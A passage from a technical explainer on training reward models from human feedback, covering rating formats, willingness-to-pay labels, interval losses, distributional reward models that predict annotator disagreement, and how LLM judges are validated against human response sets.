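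Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also compared ratings with comparisons as training data for the same replies, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The results on RewardBench were close:

| Training data and loss | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with fixed margins | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

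Comparisons did not have a clear advantage over point ratings, and using both helped a little. The difference between two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. The same people gave the ratings and then the comparisons, so the two may agree more than they would if different people had given them.

### Why order cannot settle the choice between models

All of these methods infer how large an improvement is from answers about which reply is better, sometimes with a grade attached. Whitfill and Slocum prove that order alone cannot guarantee the right choice between two language models. The argument needs only two people and two prompts:

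1. Model A gives the better reply to a medical question, and model B writes the better poem. Ruth and Ines agree about both.
2. Ruth values the medical improvement at 10 and the improvement in the poem at 1, so she prefers model A overall. Ines values them at 1 and 10, so she prefers model B.
3. If each of them compares the replies prompt by prompt, they give identical answers.
4. A training method that sees only these answers has to choose the same model for Ruth as for Ines. Whichever model it chooses, it is wrong for one of them.

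More data of the same kind would not help, because Ruth and Ines would keep giving the same answers to the same questions. Adding a tie option would make no difference either, because neither thinks the replies are about equal.

Grades would help in this example, because Ruth could call the medical reply "much better" and the poem "slightly better". But any fixed set of grades has a highest one, and two people could both choose it for an improvement that one values at 10 and the other at 100. The problem can therefore return when the differences are larger.

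The proof assumes that people answer without randomness, so it leaves out the inconsistency that Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model use to infer the sizes of preferences. Whitfill and Slocum object separately to inferring sizes this way. Removing an obvious spelling mistake from a reply and removing dangerous medical advice would each win close to 100% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one answer per pair, which makes it impossible to measure a pair's share of wins directly.

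To choose between models, a developer needs score differences to be in a common unit across prompts, but the scores don't need a common zero. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to the medical question doesn't affect the comparison, because every model has to answer that question. But doubling the differences between those replies' scores can change which model is better overall.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

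Whitfill and Slocum use money as the unit. Their annotators chose the better of two replies and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If the stated amount is w, the loss is

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

so the model learns score differences that match the amounts. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs from two public datasets. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time for each answer, but the researchers did not time this.

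In the most direct test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better reply to each prompt, stated the amounts and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO trained on the amounts selected a model they preferred, or liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO trained on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods selected different models, those rates were 92% for the amounts and 33% for the choices.

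This shows that people's amounts are consistent with their overall preferences when they can keep all the prompts in mind. But an annotator could have added up the three amounts before naming a favorite, which would make the agreement partly automatic. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising early results, so the gap may be smaller in a new study.

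They then trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on the full dataset. They used a separate language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to assess whether replies differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
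| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, training on amounts improved the results for pairs that annotators considered important, but it made them worse on style. That tradeoff is sensible for a medical assistant. Users of a writing assistant might care mostly about style, so the developer would have to check that annotators had such users in mind when they named their amounts.

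The evidence for a better chatbot is weaker. Both versions favored the preferred reply about half the time, no better than guessing. The results also depended heavily on how closely training kept the model to its starting point. A looser setting gave 50% for choices and 65% for amounts, while a tighter one gave 34% for both. On Arena-Hard, both chatbots lost or drew at least 94% of the time, and the researchers give no margin of error for the difference between them.

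The result was much clearer in a simulation that took amounts from an existing reward model, where training on the amounts produced average rewards 50% higher than training on choices. The simulation shows how much amounts could help if people stated them without error.

### Hypothetical money and different purses

Nobody had to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different, but that research did not concern chatbot replies. If people overstated every amount by the same factor, the choice between models would stay the same, because all the score differences would be multiplied by one number. Overstating some kinds of improvement more than others could change the choice. For example, someone might name an inflated sum for avoiding medical errors because it seems the responsible answer, but a realistic one for better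 formatting.

Amounts also differ between people for reasons unrelated to the replies. For example, five dollars means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. If Omar values three improvements at $1, $2 and $9 and Ruth values them at $10, $20 and $90, their scaled amounts are identical.

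Projects use the same kind of rescaling for point ratings, and it has the same weakness there. If Omar judged only trivial pairs, dividing by his small spread would make his trivial differences count as much as another annotator's serious ones. Assigning pairs to annotators at random reduces this problem. But if Omar cares less than Ruth about what chatbots write, rescaling also hides that difference.

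Annotators also disagreed about the replies themselves. When several of them judged the same small set of pairs, their answers matched about 67% of the time. Only one person judged each pair in the training data, so the model could not learn which amounts people would disagree about.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's choices from strongest to weakest preference and trains the model to reproduce that order. This avoids comparing strengths between people. Strength can be measured by an explicit grade or by something indirect such as speed, compared only with the same annotator's speed on other choices, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

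Suppose an annotator made one strong choice and one weak one, with score differences of s₁ and s₂ in favor of the chosen replies. The model gives this order the probability

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator represents a difference of zero, which ranks last because the annotator preferred the chosen reply in both cases. With a single choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Training raises the probability given by the formula, which widens the difference for the strong choice relative to the weak one.

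On artificial data with simulated response times, this method matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. The same approach could work with amounts of money, using only the order of each person's amounts. This would protect against exaggeration but discard the information that one improvement was worth ten times as much as another, which is the reason for asking about money.

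### Training on ranges

Reward models could be trained on range ratings in several ways, but no published work seems to have tested this. The methods below are standard in statistics, and researchers have used them for other kinds of prediction.

**No loss inside the range.** If an annotator gives a range from L to U and the model's score is r, the loss can be

max(0, L − r) + max(0, r − U)

The loss is zero for any prediction in the range and grows with the distance outside it. *Maximum Margin Interval Trees* (2017) uses this loss and a version that squares the distance. A point rating is a range of zero width, as *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets* (2023) notes, so a project could mix point ratings and ranges.

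For "Oh, that's just perfect.", a score of 5 would have a loss of 1 under Ruth's range of 4 to 4 and no loss under Omar's range of 2 to 6. The loss suits acceptable ranges, because an annotator who would accept any rating from 3 to 5 has no objection to a 3. If everyone gives the same wide range, however, their answers don't show where in that range the score should be. *Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) shows that similar items can help narrow down the score if the model has to give them similar scores.

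They also examined a more cautious loss, the largest error that any value in the range could imply. With absolute errors, this loss equals the distance from r to the midpoint plus half the width. Training cannot change the width, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned from the midpoints. Squared errors are worse, because a wide range pulls the score towards its midpoint harder than a narrow one does. A project that collects ranges to record doubt should avoid both versions.

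In tests on tables of numerical data, the loss with no penalty inside the range generally did well when the true value could lie anywhere in that range. Training on midpoints did best when the true value was usually near the middle. The midpoint would be a poor target for Omar, who thinks 2 and 6 are both more likely than 4.

**An interval-censored likelihood.** Statisticians call a value interval-censored when they know only that it lies between two bounds. Suppose the annotator has a rating in mind that equals the model's score r plus random error with a logistic distribution of scale b. The probability that this rating lies in the range is

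P(L ≤ rating ≤ U) = σ((U − r) / b) − σ((L − r) / b)

and the loss is −log of this probability. A range of zero width would have a probability of zero, so on a scale of whole numbers a project can extend every range by half a point at each end. Ruth's range becomes 3.5 to 4.5 and Omar's becomes 1.5 to 6.5. With b = 0.5, moving the score from 4 to 5 raises Ruth's loss by 0.74 and Omar's by only 0.04. Ruth's certainty therefore gives her about 20 times as much influence over this change, which is a problem if she is certain and wrong.

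Afsharrad and colleagues' loss for graded answers has the same form, applied to the difference between two scores. Training estimates the cut-points in that loss, and all annotators share them. With range ratings, each annotator supplies the bounds, so differences in how they use the scale remain. Ines's 4 would pull the score towards 4 even though she means what Ruth would call a 6. The model could include a separate shift for each annotator, estimated from all of that person's ranges.

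**Derived comparisons as soft labels.** A project can avoid differences in how people use the scale by converting each person's ranges into comparisons before training. Under the overlap rule, a clear win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. The average across annotators is then the soft label in the cross-entropy loss. The three annotators who produced one vote for each answer would give a soft label of 0.5.

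The label could also reflect how much two ranges overlap. For the annotator whose ranges overlapped slightly, with a 94% probability that item B was higher, the label would be 0.94 in favor of B instead of 0.5. This keeps more information, but it assumes that every value within a range is equally likely and that the annotator's uncertainty about one item is independent of their uncertainty about the other. The second assumption fails when an annotator is unsure how strict to be.

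A soft label of 0.75, whether it comes from ranges or graded answers, might reflect one annotator's doubt or a real division between several people, and the reward model learns the same score difference in both cases. Using the counts of wins, losses and ties in a Rao-Kupper loss would keep the ties separate, but the model would still produce only one score per reply.

To test whether any of this improves a reward model, researchers could collect point ratings, ranges and comparisons for the same replies, giving each group of annotators the same total working time. They could then train one model on each set and test all the models on new comparisons by other people. The results would show whether the widths of the ranges add anything that their midpoints lack.

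## Training reward models to predict disagreement

Suppose half of a chatbot's users like long, detailed answers and the other half want two sentences. They will disagree about a 350-word reply, but an ordinary reward model gives it one score, probably near the middle. A dull reply that everyone finds acceptable could get the same score.

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of scores for each reply. The prediction can take one of the forms that projects use to store people's answers, such as an average and a variance. The dull reply would have a narrow distribution and the long one a wide one. A developer could use these distributions to flag contested replies, to steer the chatbot away from replies that some people strongly dislike, or to adapt replies to the user.

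### A mean and a spread for each reply

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed a reward model that predicts disagreement to deal with "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer replies that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention it, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the grant.

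This happens because the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by how often they win on average, regardless of the margin, which is a voting rule known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Their alternative gives each reply a mean score μ and a spread σ, the standard deviation of a bell curve. If the scores of replies A and B vary independently,

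P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each item. The spread represents variation between people or circumstances, so it should remain however much data a project collects. Other methods estimate uncertainty that shrinks with more data. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates confidence intervals for a single underlying reward. A reply could have a precisely estimated average even if readers disagree about it.

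### The spread has no fixed unit

If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the fraction in the formula is 1/√2, or 0.71, and A wins 76% of the time. If the means are 2 apart and both spreads are 2, the fraction is 2/√8, which is also 0.71, so A still wins 76% of the time and no number of pairwise choices can distinguish the two cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

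Annotators usually compare replies only with others to the same prompt, so the data allow a different unit for every prompt. The choice of unit would matter little if all prompts shared it, because doubling every mean and spread does not change which reply has the higher mean, or which has the higher mean minus one spread. But a model could double the means and spreads for a medical question, leave those for a poem alone, and fit the answers equally well. Which prompt appears more contested then depends on how the model generalizes from similar prompts.

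Comparing two replies to a prompt isn't enough to separate the gap between their means from their spreads. If annotators split evenly, the means must be equal, but the spreads could be anything. Once an arbitrary zero and unit are fixed, n replies have 2n − 2 unknown means and spreads, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to determine them. A prompt therefore needs at least four replies before its own comparisons could be enough, and each pair needs many annotators.

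Liu, Lu and Sun face a similar problem with annotators' reliability. They multiply the reward difference by a factor that depends on the annotator, so doubling all the factors and halving all the rewards leaves the product unchanged. They solve this by assuming that part of the factor is known in advance.

### Helpful and harmless answers in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on the combined data without recording which instruction applied to each comparison. They also tried a categorical version, which gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the predicted distribution can have more than one peak.

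The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply's distribution. Both versions had their lowest r² on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, a sign that information was missing. For the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two versions differ so much on the same data that r² is not a reliable measure of how much people disagree. The categorical version also depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing between scores, because its loss uses only their order.

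The researchers then presented the models with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, known as jailbreaks. They counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one. The "cautious" models ranked replies by the score at the lowest 1% of each distribution, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ:

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
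|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores made the reward models worse at rejecting harmful replies until the researchers scored each reply by the lower end of its distribution. A harmful reply can have a high average score because it is helpful, but its spread is also high because the two groups of annotators would judge it differently. Using the lower end reduced helpfulness accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the single-score model. It would also penalize replies that divide people for reasons other than harm, such as a harmless joke that half the audience loves and half finds tedious.

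### Real disagreements about chatbot replies

HH-RLHF has a known division built into it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for divisions that arose naturally in two datasets that kept each annotator's answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could declare ties. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both replies in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between the ratings. Annotators favored different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent.

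Some of these splits could be accidents. If everyone agreed about a pair but each of four annotators clicked the wrong reply 10% of the time, their answers would still differ for 34% of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
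| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |

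Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The researchers agreed only moderately when classifying the causes (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Most splits in the table can plausibly be explained by the replies, but an annotator can also choose carelessly between a long reply and a short one. Asking the same annotators again would show which of their preferences stay the same.

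Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict both the preferred reply and the existence of a split. They changed the mean-and-spread model in two ways. They trained it on all the answer options, including ties and strength of preference, and allowed the two replies' scores to be correlated. Someone who likes long replies will tend to score two long ones alike, so the uncertainty about their difference is smaller than two independent spreads imply. The formula for the combined variance becomes

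σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

where the correlation ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who declared a tie.

In this model, a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. These fixed cut-points also set the scale for the spread. If ρ is zero, the model predicts 22% ties for a gap of 1 with spreads of 1, but only 11% for a gap of 2 with spreads of 2. Three-way comparisons can therefore distinguish these two cases, which look identical when annotators must choose a winner, although the scale still depends on where the researchers put the cut-points.

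They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair looks more contested to the model than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority answers | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
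| Bradley-Terry, all answers | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Original mean and spread | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Revised mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

For the single-score models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of disagreement, which worked slightly worse than guessing. The revised model detected disagreement better without losing accuracy. On MultiPref, some of the improvement may come from data on ties and preference strength, which the Bradley-Terry models did not use. HelpSteer2 offers a fairer test because the researchers also trained a single-score model on its individual ratings. That model scored 0.481 for detection, while the model that predicted a distribution over the same ratings scored 0.648. Even 0.648 is modest, so a developer who used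 these models to choose pairs for review would miss many disagreements and flag many pairs on which annotators agreed.

### What anchors add

The anchors in Fang and colleagues' method are two thresholds on the quality scale. Each reply gets a label for whether it exceeds the lower threshold and another for whether it exceeds the higher one, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are 3 and 5. If 84% of judgments put a reply above 3 and 16% put it above 5, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 4 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 4 but the spread is 2. In general, if q₁ and q₂ are the shares above thresholds τ₁ and τ₂,

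σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

μ = τ₁ + σΦ⁻¹(q₁)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a distance from the mean, measured in spreads. The thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale, which pairwise choices alone do not. Training minimizes the usual loss on the preference data plus a second loss for predicting the labels.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues produced the labels by scoring each reply with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with a DeepSeek language model as judge, then dividing the scores into three bands. This gives each reply one label per threshold, not the share of people who would place the reply above it. The labels can set the unit, but they contain no direct information about human disagreement.

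They trained models with three billion parameters on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, the later HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, in which other reward models supply the preferences. They then tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences. For the two datasets below, accuracy was:

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
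| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a spread alone made little difference, while adding the anchors clearly helped on RewardBench. Fixing the unit may not explain that gain, because changing the unit for all replies never changes which one has the higher mean. The labels also reflect a strong model's opinion of each reply, which would probably help a single-score model too. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from the spread. On PPE-P, the gains were smaller and inconsistent. With MultiPref as training data, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3% and the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels scored 58.2%.

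There is some evidence that anchors made the predicted spreads more useful. Without anchors, the predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened this correlation. When the researchers used the anchored model to choose the best of several replies, ranking by lower quantiles produced better choices, as scored by another reward model. Anchored models also stayed stable when the researchers trained a chatbot on their scores, while the quality of the chatbot trained with the unanchored model soon fell. These results rely on machine scores of quality, so they don't show that the spreads match disagreement between people.

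*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar labels in a categorical model. During training, it restricts replies labeled good, normal or bad to different parts of the rating scale. The labels raised average accuracy on three tests by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size.

### Distributions with several peaks

A bell curve is a poor fit for the divided opinions on the 350-word reply, because it puts the most probability in the middle, where nobody's opinion lies. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that doesn't assume a shape in advance. The model borrows a method from image generation. It starts with random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by the prompt and the reply, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster in several places.

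The main version of the diffusion model was trained on 569,000 examples rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 across six tests, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, a single-score model trained on the same data, and 64.1 for QRM, which predicts fixed quantiles. Its lead over QRM depends on one test, RMB, where it scored 78.0 and QRM scored 61.1. Without RMB, the diffusion model averages 63.9 and QRM 64.7. Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent single-score model trained on far more data, averaged 76.9 across all six tests.

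Wang, He and colleagues also compared the predicted scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points. Predicting the dataset's overall distribution for every reply gave 1.03, so the diffusion model had learned something about individual replies. For correctness, the model did better than this baseline on Wasserstein distance (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on the other two measures.

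These comparisons don't show that several peaks are necessary. The only bell curve among the baselines was the same for every reply, so a separate bell curve for each reply might have done as well. The diffusion model also produced several peaks for some replies that people agreed on. Its scores fell into separate groups for 63.2% of replies that had both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of replies whose ratings were no more than one point apart. With three to five ratings per reply, the data will have missed some real disagreement, but probably not enough to explain all of the cases in the second group.

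The distributions were more useful for deciding when not to answer than for choosing between responses. When the model skipped the 30% of cases where its distributions overlapped most, its accuracy on the RMB tests rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. A single-score model can also skip cases where two scores are close, so this gain should be compared with the gain from that simpler rule. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 times the spread from each mean improved its choices by less than 0.4 points.

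### What range ratings could contribute

All these models have to infer spread from answers that don't record it directly. Range ratings would record part of it in the width of each annotator's range. The method is untested, so any benefit is only inferred from how the existing models work.

Suppose six people rate two comments. Everyone gives the first comment a range of 2 to 6. For the second, four people are sure of 4, one is sure of 2 and one is sure of 6. If every position in a range is equally likely, both comments have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1.33. A model that predicts one spread per item would not distinguish them, although the first comment needs more context and the second divides people who are sure of their ratings. With ranges, a developer could train one output to predict the average width and another to predict the variance of the midpoints. The near-zero correlation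 between width and disagreement in the Goldilocks data suggests that the two outputs would often differ.

Ranges could also replace the machine-made anchor labels, so that the labels come from the people whose disagreement the model is supposed to predict. With thresholds of 3 and 5, Ruth's range of 4 to 4 places "Oh, that's just perfect." above 3 and below 5. Omar's range of 2 to 6 includes both thresholds, so it doesn't place the sentence above or below either one. His point rating of 4 would have produced the same labels as Ruth's range.

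The model would still have to adjust for each person's habits in using the scale and drawing ranges, and a project would still need several annotators per item.

### The choice that a distribution leaves open

The main objection to predicting disagreement is that a prediction doesn't tell a developer what to do about it. Take three replies to a student who asks how to pay for college. Suppose 80% of students don't need the Pell Grant and 20% do, and they would rate the replies from 0 to 10 as follows:

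| Reply | Students who don't need the grant | Students who need it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grant out | 8 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Mentions it briefly | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Focuses on it | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |

Averaging selects the reply that leaves the grant out. A rule that protects the worst-off group selects the brief mention, because neither group rates it below 6. Ranking by the mean minus one spread also selects the brief mention here, with scores of 5.0, 6.4 and 4.0 for the three replies. Personalizing gives each group its favorite, which raises the average to 8.4.

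Choosing the reply with the highest average rating depends on having the right mix of annotators. The brief mention would win if between a quarter and a third of students needed the grant, and the reply that focuses on it would win if more than a third did. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the students who need the grant rated its omission 1 instead of 3, the average for the reply that omits it would fall to 6.6, and the brief mention would win. Protecting the worst-off group is even easier to manipulate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

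Personalizing requires knowing which scores came from the same person, and separate distributions for each reply leave this out. They show that 20% of students give the first reply a 3 and that 20% give the last one a 10, but not that these are the same students. A model that treated the scores as independent would predict that the first reply beats the last 64% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by estimating a hidden variable for each user and making the reward depend on it. Even averaging can require knowing who gave which answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that the average reward across types of user cannot be determined from anonymous comparisons.

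Another approach is to train several reward models, each with a consistent ranking of all the replies. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose the models and their weights so that the weighted share of models scoring one reply above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On four datasets, two to four models often matched the votes better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. That baseline is weak because it treats every vote as unanimous, while a Bradley-Terry model can predict split votes.

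Matching the pairwise votes does not recover the actual groups of annotators either. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among replies A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favorite. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so B is the favorite of half. Asking annotators to rank all three replies would show which case holds.

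Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use their set of models. A chatbot can present several views or combine them into one answer, select the model that suits the user, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random selection preserves variety in stories or images, but on the question about college it would give students who need the grant their preferred reply only one time in five. On highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

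Some developers may prefer to learn less from disputed cases. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but in the college example it would reduce the influence of the comparisons that involve the grant.

A single score doesn't avoid the choice either, because it applies the Borda count whether or not anyone has decided that this is fair. The training data may also no longer contain the information needed to apply a different rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends recording who disagrees with whom, about which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should respond. Choices between two replies, stored without annotator identifiers, record none of this for individual annotators.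 Range ratings would record all three if each person had an anonymous identifier and several people rated the same items.

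## Evaluating models and automated judges

Having people rate every output of every new model is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model, called a judge, instead. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually test a judge. Several people rate each item in a sample, and the developers combine their ratings into a single label, often the majority's choice. The more often the judge gives the same label, the better it scores.

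This works if every item has one right answer. Suppose the question is whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is toxic, and the form allows only "yes" or "no". Omar finds both answers reasonable, but he has to pick one. If most people pick "no" and the judge answers "yes", the developers count an error, even if many of those people would also have accepted "yes".

### Marking every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators to mark every option they consider reasonable. The marked options form the annotator's response set. A yes/no question has three possible response sets (only "yes", only "no", or both), but an ordinary forced-choice form allows only two answers, so annotators with different opinions can give the same answer.

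Suppose ten people judge each of two comments, and those who find both answers reasonable pick "yes" half the time:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choices | People who accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 yes, 7 no | 3 |
| Second comment | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 yes, 7 no | 6 |

Storing the full split of 3 to 7 instead of the majority label would not help, because it is the same for both comments.

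An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes this as two steps between people's opinions and the data:

forced choices = F × E × response sets

Here "response sets" means the share of people who would hold each set after careful thought. E contains the probabilities that people mark a different set by mistake, and F contains the probabilities of each forced choice given the set they marked. The table assumes no mistakes. If two of the six people who accept both answers for the second comment overlooked "yes", they would answer "no". The other four would split evenly, and the forced choices would total 2 yes and 8 no.

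A website might decide to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Under that rule, it should hide the second comment and keep the first. Suppose judge A rates both answers as reasonable for the second comment but outputs "yes" when it has to choose one, while judge B rates only "no" as reasonable. Only judge B matches the majority label, so it scores higher on the usual test. If the developers ask for response sets instead, judge A's set includes the "yes" that six people accept, and judge B's does not.

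### How much worse the usual choice was

Guerdan and colleagues used forced choices and response sets to choose among nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge chosen with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. In an example from the study's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced choices.

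Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. Developers can use these to reconstruct which answers people would have accepted if they know how many of those who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". In the example, that is none of the seven people for the first comment and three of the seven for the second, but the forced choices don't show either number. The repository suggests estimating this by collecting about 100 ratings in both formats, or trying several values to see whether the ranking of the judges changes. Its sample code for a toxicity dataset simply sets the reconstruction parameter to 0.4. A comparison of judges on old data can therefore depend partly on an assumption about what people would have accepted.

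With only two or three options, response sets may be easier to give than forced choices, because annotators don't have to choose between reasonable answers. With many options, response sets may take longer. According to the repository, nobody has measured this properly. It also reports that hurried, error-prone response sets still rank judges reliably, because the errors affect only the human side of the comparison. But some errors would make the ranking unreliable. If hurried annotators mostly overlooked "yes", for example, judge B would look better again.

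### Response sets on an ordered scale

On a rating scale, an acceptable range is a response set without gaps. If Ruth would accept any rating from 3 to 5, her range and her response set contain the same information. If Omar would accept only 2 and 6, his range also includes 3, 4 and 5. A seven-point scale allows 127 response sets but only 28 ranges.

The extra detail in a response set can take more work to collect, because annotators may have to decide about every point on the scale, while a range needs only two bounds however long the scale is. On a continuous slider, only a range is practical. A project could use ranges by default and let annotators add a second range when they see two separate readings.

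Response sets also suit comparisons with three possible answers. A rater who judges two comments equally toxic marks only "about equal". A rater who cannot tell which is worse can mark all three answers, and one who is sure only that the first comment is at least as toxic as the second can mark "greater" and "about equal".

As with ranges, the instructions matter. They should tell annotators whether to mark every answer that is correct under some reading of the question or every answer that might be the single correct one.

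### Three measures, three different winners

Once a project has collected distributions or ranges from people, it needs a way to score a judge against them. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 7 and also state which ratings they would accept:

- Four people choose 2 and would accept only 2.
- Three people choose 4 and would accept 3 to 5.
- Three people choose 5 and would accept 4 to 5.

The developers run each of three judges on the comment many times. Judge A always outputs 2 and judge B always outputs 4. Judge C outputs 2 in 40% of runs, 4 in 30% and 5 in 30%.

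| Judge | Hit rate | Distance from people's ratings | Answers inside people's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1.5 points | 40% |
| B | 0% | 1.1 points | 60% |
| C | 40% | 0 points | 52% |

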